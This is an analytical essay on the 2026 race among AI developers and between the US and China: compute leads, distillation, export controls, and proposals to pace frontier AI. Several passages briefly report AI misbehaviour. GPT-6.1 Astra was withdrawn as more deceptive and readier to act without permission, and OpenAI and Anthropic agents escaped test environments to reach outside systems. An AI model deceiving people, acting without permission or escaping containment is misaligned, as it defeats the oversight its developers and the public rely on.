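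That 20% monitoring overhead would put a developer at a modest competitive disadvantage. If it applied to all of the developer's training compute, it would cause a one-time loss of 0.4 to 0.9 ECI points, or roughly two to four weeks of progress. The median leader on the index stays ahead for seven weeks. Rebuilding a secure research system can take longer, so such delays probably matter more to competitors than the monitoring overhead.

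Companies have also held products back. Before the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let selected partners use it to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow down releases.

The cancelled model does not clearly show safety winning against commercial pressure, because its safety problems also made it a worse product. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one about what would be good for users.

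None of these cases refutes the claim that competition reduces safety effort, because a company may do twice as much safety work as last year and still do less than it would without rivals. The growth at OpenAI followed a serious incident, so it is better evidence of how the company responds to visible harm than of how it responds to competitors.

### Models the public cannot see

Public rankings include only released models, but companies also compete with models they use internally. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model may be useful to the company long before its release to customers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It began releasing the model about four weeks later, a period more than half as long as a typical stay at the top of the index.

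Such delays can make the company that is behind appear to be ahead. Suppose company A finishes a model that scores 160 in January and releases it in April, while company B finishes and releases one that scores 157 in February. Public scores show B taking the lead in February and A regaining it in April, but A was ahead the whole time. Ranking companies by public scores also favours those that test less. At 14 points a year, three more months of testing put a company 3.5 points behind where it would otherwise be, nearly twice the average gap between one record and the next.

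Keeping a model off the market does not necessarily slow the company that built it. Its staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and OpenAI plans to train future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety rule that applies only to releases can therefore do little to slow competition in research. Altman acknowledged this weakness when he said that earlier policies had focused on finished models, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before certain large reinforcement-learning runs.

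Hidden models also leave each company guessing about its rivals, which makes false beliefs about a race more likely.

### What would test the two claims

To test whether rivalry speeds up research, researchers would need a case where a company lost a rival for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a court ruling or a fire at a data centre. If rivalry does speed up research, the remaining company's research should then slow down. Researchers would have to measure its pace using the company's internal scores for its models, dated by when each model finished training.

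The closest example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training. But the same kind of problem affected Anthropic, which soon found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Siegler lists other possible reasons for the lull, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public.

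In late September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later. It may have expected to lose its lead, since Google and OpenAI released their own flagship models within nine days. The release could also mean that a leader does not slow down even when it could do so without losing its lead.

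One could test whether competition reduces safety effort by comparing testing times for launches with and without a rival launch close by. Suppose testing times typically vary by 15 days around their average, and pressure from a rival cuts them by 10 days. An 80% chance of detecting that cut at the 5% significance level would require about 35 launches in each group. OpenAI and Anthropic together released 26 models in the first 46 weeks of 2026, many of them small, and the Financial Times report compares only two models.

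An auditor with access to company records could better measure whether competition leads companies to drop tests. Before each launch, the company would list the tests it planned to run, and the auditor would check which ones it dropped before and after a rival announced a release. Each launch would then provide its own comparison, so the auditor could detect a real effect from far fewer launches. The auditor would also need to know why the company dropped each test, because dropping a test that has become useless does no harm.

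## Competition between the United States and China

AI companies also compete across borders, where governments can decide who gets chips. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Chinese developers have kept the gap this small despite having far less computing power, partly by learning from American models and using American chips.

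### What the two governments want

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The plan calls for fewer regulations on AI companies, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on what rivals can buy. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts".

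The administration has not always acted that way. Sacks himself pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, and in January 2026 the government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China.

China's main AI plan, "AI Plus", which its cabinet issued in August 2025, focuses on adoption. It aims for the uptake of AI-equipped devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers and most of the industry as more interested in efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan, who gave the same assessment to a congressional committee, adds that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips.

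Both governments have committed large sums of public money to chips. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise factories, and China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Both sums cover many kinds of chips besides those for AI, and the Chinese fund buys shares in companies rather than giving grants, so the figures show only that the two efforts are of similar size.

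Private investment is much less evenly split between the two countries. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion that year, according to MeriTalk.

### Whether China is racing for the frontier

After Washington approved sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. This is the best evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry to reach the frontier. It would probably have let companies buy the chips if it expected the next few months to decide the competition, so its choice suggests that it expects the competition to last for many years.

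Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long". Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that smaller developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. They therefore have reason to pursue frontier models whatever the government prefers.

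The evidence suggests that China's government is focused on adoption and self-sufficiency, while several Chinese companies are trying to catch the American leaders. This could change quickly if officials came to believe that one breakthrough would decide the competition. If they concentrated the country's scarce chips in one or two developers, that would be a strong sign of such a change. Better models alone would not be a strong sign, because China also needs good models to spread AI throughout its factories.

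### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On 28 May 2025, DeepSeek updated its R1 model, which scored 141.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1 had passed that level on 17 December 2024, so the Chinese model was a little over five months behind. If no better Chinese model had appeared by late July, the gap would have grown to seven months. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, so a figure for any one day can be misleading.

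scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the follower's own pace. Suppose China is seven months behind a frontier that has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 8 points. If Chinese models improve by only 10 points a year, they will need almost ten months to cover that distance.

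The gap can also look different in months than in points. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, a group that includes many leading Chinese ones, have trailed closed models by four months but by 8 points, which is seven months of progress at the average pace. The two measures can differ because the top score rises in jumps. If it rose from 149 to 154 four months ago and to 158 last month, a model that scores 150 today is four months and 8 points behind.

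Release dates probably understate the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, which would make it about nine months. The two months are one writer's estimate, and the adjustment should count only how much longer American developers hold back their models than Chinese developers do.

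CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports a lower estimate from DeepSeek itself, which put its V4 model, released in April 2026, about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

By contrast, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found China had nearly closed the performance gap with the United States. This is based on a 2.7% difference in scores on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

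A percentage of an Arena score has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction about which model wins, but it would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 39-point difference itself is meaningful, because it implies that voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

That lead is narrow, but it reflects which answers people like. Two models can write equally pleasing replies to everyday questions even if only one can finish a day-long programming task. This is also why the AI Index reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while only American models have led Epoch AI's index. The often-quoted fall from a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 also mixes two measures, because the earlier figures come from benchmarks and the current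 lead is a share of an Arena score.

China's other strengths add to the impression that it is catching up. The AI Index ranks it first in patents, publications and industrial robots. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many such advantages matter little to frontier models, and that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. Robots and adoption may still determine who gains most from AI, but they do not narrow the gap at the frontier.

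### From more chips to a longer lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much Chinese AI developers depend on American ones. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP calculates that this should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

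The conversion from chips to months can be checked with the growth rates of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* a year, a developer with *R* times as much compute as a rival should be ahead by

12 × log *R* / log *G* months

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and estimates for algorithmic efficiency run from 3 to 60 times.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute (*G*) | Lead from 16 times the compute | Lead from 10 times | Lead from 5 times |
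|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 12.3 months | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 9.8 months | 8.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 60 times | 300 times | 5.8 months | 4.8 months | 3.4 months |

IFP's expected lead of 13 months is close to the top row of the table. Using that row is reasonable because the highest efficiency estimates come from developers who were catching up and could copy others. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, the expected lead is already more than three months shorter, so distillation would explain less of the difference between the expected and actual leads.

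The compute ratio is just as uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold American advantage for the two countries as a whole. In the top row, that alone produces a seven-month lead, without any distillation. IFP's ratio of 16 suits the question better because it compares the leading developers, while national totals include chips used for other work. Even so, the answer depends on which Chinese companies are counted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but Alibaba and ByteDance are far richer than either.

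An August 2026 IFP report on automated AI research gives different figures, putting the American compute advantage at tenfold and the current lead at about eight months. It adds that stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months, citing an American industry estimate. Without distillation, a tenfold advantage would therefore give a lead of about 15 months, whereas IFP's other version gives only 13 months for a 16-fold advantage. The two versions cannot be using the same conversion from compute to months. Both put the effect of distillation at six or seven months, but the sources for that figure are too weak for the agreement to be very reassuring.

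### How much distillation explains

Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on programming by AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Alibaba had carried out 151 million exchanges within three months.

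These counts come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses. They are also a poor guide to how much those firms gained, because a small set of well-chosen examples can help a model more than millions of routine answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are an excellent starting point for training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

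IFP based its estimate of 6.5 months partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, in which smaller models learned from the outputs of R1. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see its full reasoning. A company that copies Claude sees less of the model's reasoning, so the benefit may be smaller. But distillation is only one way to follow a leader. Chinese developers can also read American research, hire people who know which methods worked, or wait a few months and buy the same training data at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

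A company that follows the leader can spend less because most research spending goes toward finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A follower that could skip half of the other 90% would need about 55% of the leader's spending to reach the same point. These savings help a company catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

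Distillation also depends on chips. IFP notes that a small model learns less from a much larger teacher, and a company short of chips has to build smaller models. Tighter chip controls would therefore reduce the benefit of distillation, so treating compute and distillation as separate amounts to add and subtract is only a rough approximation.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo on the problem. Its measures include sharing intelligence with the companies and looking for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, according to Asia Times.

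Chinese developers can get around some of these defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through other countries, and a programming agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If distillation keeps Chinese models six months closer to American ones, and the defences hold despite these workarounds, the gap should widen over the next year. But the US government tightened its chip controls in the same months, so a wider gap would not by itself show whether the defences or the chip controls had caused it.

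### Whether Chinese developers are more efficient

If Chinese developers can get more out of each chip, they would rely less on American models to stay close to them in performance. DeepSeek made this idea famous when it said it had trained a model for just $6 million. That figure understates the full cost of development because it covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it.

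Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 in July 2025 that scored 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's data put its training compute at an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 4, released the same month, scored only two points higher with about 100 times as much training compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August, scored 139.6 with almost exactly as much compute as Qwen3. The intervals around the Qwen3 and gpt-oss scores overlap slightly, so the real difference could be small.

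These comparisons show that Chinese companies can build very good models with little training compute, but not that they found better methods, since a model trained on another model's outputs would also look efficient. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare Chinese and American models trained from scratch on the same data. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to discover improvements faster than those with many, because new methods come from experiments, which require chips. DeepSeek's real innovations also help American companies, which can read about them.

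### What the export controls restrict

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricts the machines and parts China would need to make its own. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips use.

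These measures have held back Chinese production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. IFP estimates the American advantage at 50 to 100 times in production, but only about 10 times in the compute that companies can use, because China still gets so many American chips.

China gets much of its AI compute from smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the country's compute. IFP estimates that smuggled chips provide a fifth and rented chips nearly another quarter. Renting was legal until recently. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model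 on rented Nvidia chips there.

American policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. It approved sales of the H200 in January 2026.

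On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls with a rule on remote access to advanced chips, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a company based in China, or with a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their use changes. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because of the risk that chips will be passed on.

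The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about six months to train a model like Qwen3 and more than 50 years to train one like Grok 4. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments and modest models, but not for a frontier training run.

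The effect of chip export controls depends largely on enforcement. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the investigation was still under way in November 2026. Pressure on other governments can work faster. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

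### Whether the controls slow China or spur it

Supporters of the export controls point to China's chip shortage. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls, and that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the higher price amounts to a delay of about two months and the lower spending to one of about six. The controls may also explain some of the lower spending, since they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

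The November rule should make the shortage worse. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its models would slow, and the head of Alibaba has said the company's lack of computing power could become more severe over the next two years. Both companies have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which the smaller developers lack.

Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own industry. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But a rising share is weak evidence of rising supply, because the share also rises when imports fall. If Chinese factories make 40 chips and imports fall from 60 to 5, the domestic share rises from 40% to 89% with no increase in domestic production.

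China's output of AI chips is probably growing too, though not fast enough to catch up. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei makes five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025. The combined computing power of those chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and its chips are improving more. Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese production. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started to make a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

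It is also unclear how much of this effort the controls caused. China had prioritized self-sufficiency in chips for many years, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would protect its chipmakers even if American chips were freely available. The most vocal advocates on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell in China, while Anthropic, which calls the controls "incredibly successful", would gain from weaker rivals.

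Export controls on chips can slow Chinese AI now but leave China with a stronger chip industry later. Some members of Congress want to manage that trade-off with the SCALE Act, which would tie the number of chips China may import to what it can already make, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, even as Chinese factories make more of the memory those chips need.

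## Whether competitors can slow down

The American lead over China could give American developers time to slow down, but many people argue that they cannot afford to use it. 80,000 Hours describes the fear that China would keep going, and that an authoritarian government would then build the most powerful technology in history. The same argument applies to companies. It has three premises:

- If one competitor slows down, the others will not.
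- The others will then overtake it.
- Being overtaken is worse than the risk of continuing at full speed.

If all three are true, no company or country should slow down alone. The argument does not rule out an agreement for everyone to slow down together.

### Pauses, delayed releases and limits

A developer can slow down by pausing a training run, delaying a release or limiting how fast capability grows, which people in the industry call pacing. Suppose its best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year. If the developer stops all work for six weeks and then resumes at its old rate, it stays 1.6 points behind where it would have been. If it limits itself to 7 points a year, it is 7 points behind after one year and 14 after two. Delaying a release doesn't put it behind on this scale, as long as its staff keep using the model and training its successor.

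OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, after AI agents escaped restricted environments and reached outside computer systems without permission. The table compares these pauses with the year's other main slowdowns.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
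| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of the new defences |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train later models from the same base model |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller research projects |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the summer pause covered only some aspects of training. The September pause was broader but lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even stopping all frontier work everywhere for those 11 days would have set the ECI record back by only about 0.4 points.

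Anthropic's delay is longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training the model. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. The smaller projects will make up for some of the lost time.

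This delay comes closest to pacing, because Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. But Anthropic alone will decide that, and the delay does not limit how capable the finished model can be. None of the slowdowns of 2026 limited the growth of capability, and METR found that during the same months Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

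### Whether the others would keep going

Many people inside the companies say they would prefer to slow down together. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not call for an immediate pause, and they wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, since each would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same.

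On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in ETV Bharat). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November. Eleven weeks after the essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

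The companies did follow each other on outside evaluation, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started getting employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, although customer data and the design of the models remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

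OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The agreements may still satisfy the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

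So far, rivals have matched each other's statements and some precautions that required little sacrifice. When Anthropic announced its delay, within hours OpenAI proposed shared limits but did not announce a delay of its own. This is only modest evidence that rivals would refuse to slow down, because nobody has yet offered them a binding agreement.

The law may be one reason, because a court could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the fuller Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, and no American company could gain by refusing.

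Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, therefore proposes rules for Congress to enact. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to accept audits and evaluators on their premises, and regulators could block dangerous models. The law would limit both AI's role in improving itself and the growth of the most capable models.

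The White House opposes rules of this kind. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees with calls to slow down.

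All sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build more models. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that the leading developers might benefit from spending less on an endless race. Amodei says that his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would answer much of Sacks's objection, but he leaves it to regulators to decide which companies those are. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public.

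Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day it announced a six-week delay. A broker had recommended the stock that day and it had also joined a major index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests that the delay did not worry them much.

### Whether a slower leader would lose its lead

A company that slows down alone can easily lose its lead to another American company. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 3.6 ECI points ahead of Google's best model, or about three months at the recent pace. Stopping all work for six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead. If a law slowed every American company, the main remaining rivals would be Chinese companies, which are much further behind.

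ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States could slow down. In one, the government restricts inputs to AI research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. In the other, developers keep building models but delay releasing them to allow more testing. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting inputs would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might even widen it.

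A developer can give up much of its computing power and lose only a few months of its lead, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, halving a developer's compute sets it back about three months (12 × log 2 / log 15), and cutting it to a quarter sets it back about six. ChinaTalk puts the true American lead at about nine months, so American developers would have to cut their compute to about an eighth to fall to the level of their Chinese rivals.

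A rule that slows growth every year uses up more of the lead the longer it lasts. The table gives estimates of how much progress American developers would lose each year, and how long a nine-month lead would last if Chinese developers advanced at the Americans' former pace.

| American restriction | Progress lost each year | Time until a nine-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60 to 90 days before they help with research | About 1 month | About 9 years |
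| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold | About 3 months | About 3 years |
| No use of AI in AI research | About 5 months | Less than 2 years |

The first row is based on a proposal in Amodei's second essay that would require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work. With models improving by 14 ECI points a year, researchers would be using models 2.3 to 3.5 points weaker than the newest. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each point adds about 9% to research effort, so effort would be 18% to 26% lower. If algorithmic efficiency supplies about 40% of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would slow by 7% to 10%. The last row uses METR's best guess for Anthropic, which implies that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All three estimates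 are rough, and a regulator could make the wait much longer.

Chinese developers would probably slow down too, so the lead should last longer than the table suggests. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. When American progress slows, they have less to copy and must pay for more of their own experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nothing to copy, so copying can bring them close to American developers but does little to help them pull ahead.

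Chip shortages are also holding Chinese developers back. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. American developers may therefore be able to slow down somewhat without their lead shrinking.

Delayed releases work differently. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. Now suppose the American company holds the model back for six more months, until September. If the Chinese company did not need the American model, it would still catch up in October. If it depended entirely on the released model, it would catch up the following April. The American company's true lead, measured from when it finished the model, would be between nine and fifteen months.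 The lead that customers see, measured from the release, would be between one and seven months.

The American company would lose sales in the meantime, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese rivals. Longer testing also does not protect a model from theft, and it leaves the public knowing less about what the companies have built.

Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He wants to widen that lead so that democracies have more room to slow down. Qian replies that officials may never feel that the lead is large enough for them to do so. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

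### Whether being overtaken is worse than the risk

The case for continuing is strongest if the first superintelligence would give whoever controls it lasting power. An authoritarian government that had it might be able to stop anyone else from catching up, so losing a lead of a few months could have permanent consequences. Slowing down may also fail to prevent an accident. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one builds the same technology a year later, the danger is at least as great, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a delay would also mean that more people suffer and die from them.

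The best reply is that a loss of control would harm the winner as well. In their November statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that humans might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had given it the right goals. In that case, building it first would protect nobody. A developer that is overtaken may also be able to catch up. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders by following them, and American developers could do the same.

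Even if being overtaken would be terrible, it does not follow that slowing down is a mistake. Let *a* be the amount by which slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe, *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of being overtaken, and *h* how bad being overtaken is compared with a catastrophe. Slowing down is the better choice if

*a* > *b* × *h*

Suppose slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points but adds 10 points to the chance of being overtaken. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if being overtaken is less than 30% as bad as a catastrophe. If it instead adds only 2 points to the chance of being overtaken, slowing down is worthwhile even if the two outcomes are equally bad.

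Someone who greatly fears a Chinese victory can therefore support a modest slowdown while the American lead is large. Someone who thinks a slowdown would do little for safety should oppose it even if the rival seems fairly harmless. The two sides disagree about all three numbers, and nobody has measured any of them well.

Some precautions hardly affect the chance of being overtaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that rules such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing for dangerous abilities are relatively cheap. This is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation because of competition with China. It is little help in judging whether competitors can slow down, since none of these rules limits how fast models improve.

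### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow down. In September they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next round of talks set for November (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

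Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Even if it were written down, the agreement would restrict only military use of AI, so developers could keep improving their models just as fast.

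The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders' meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

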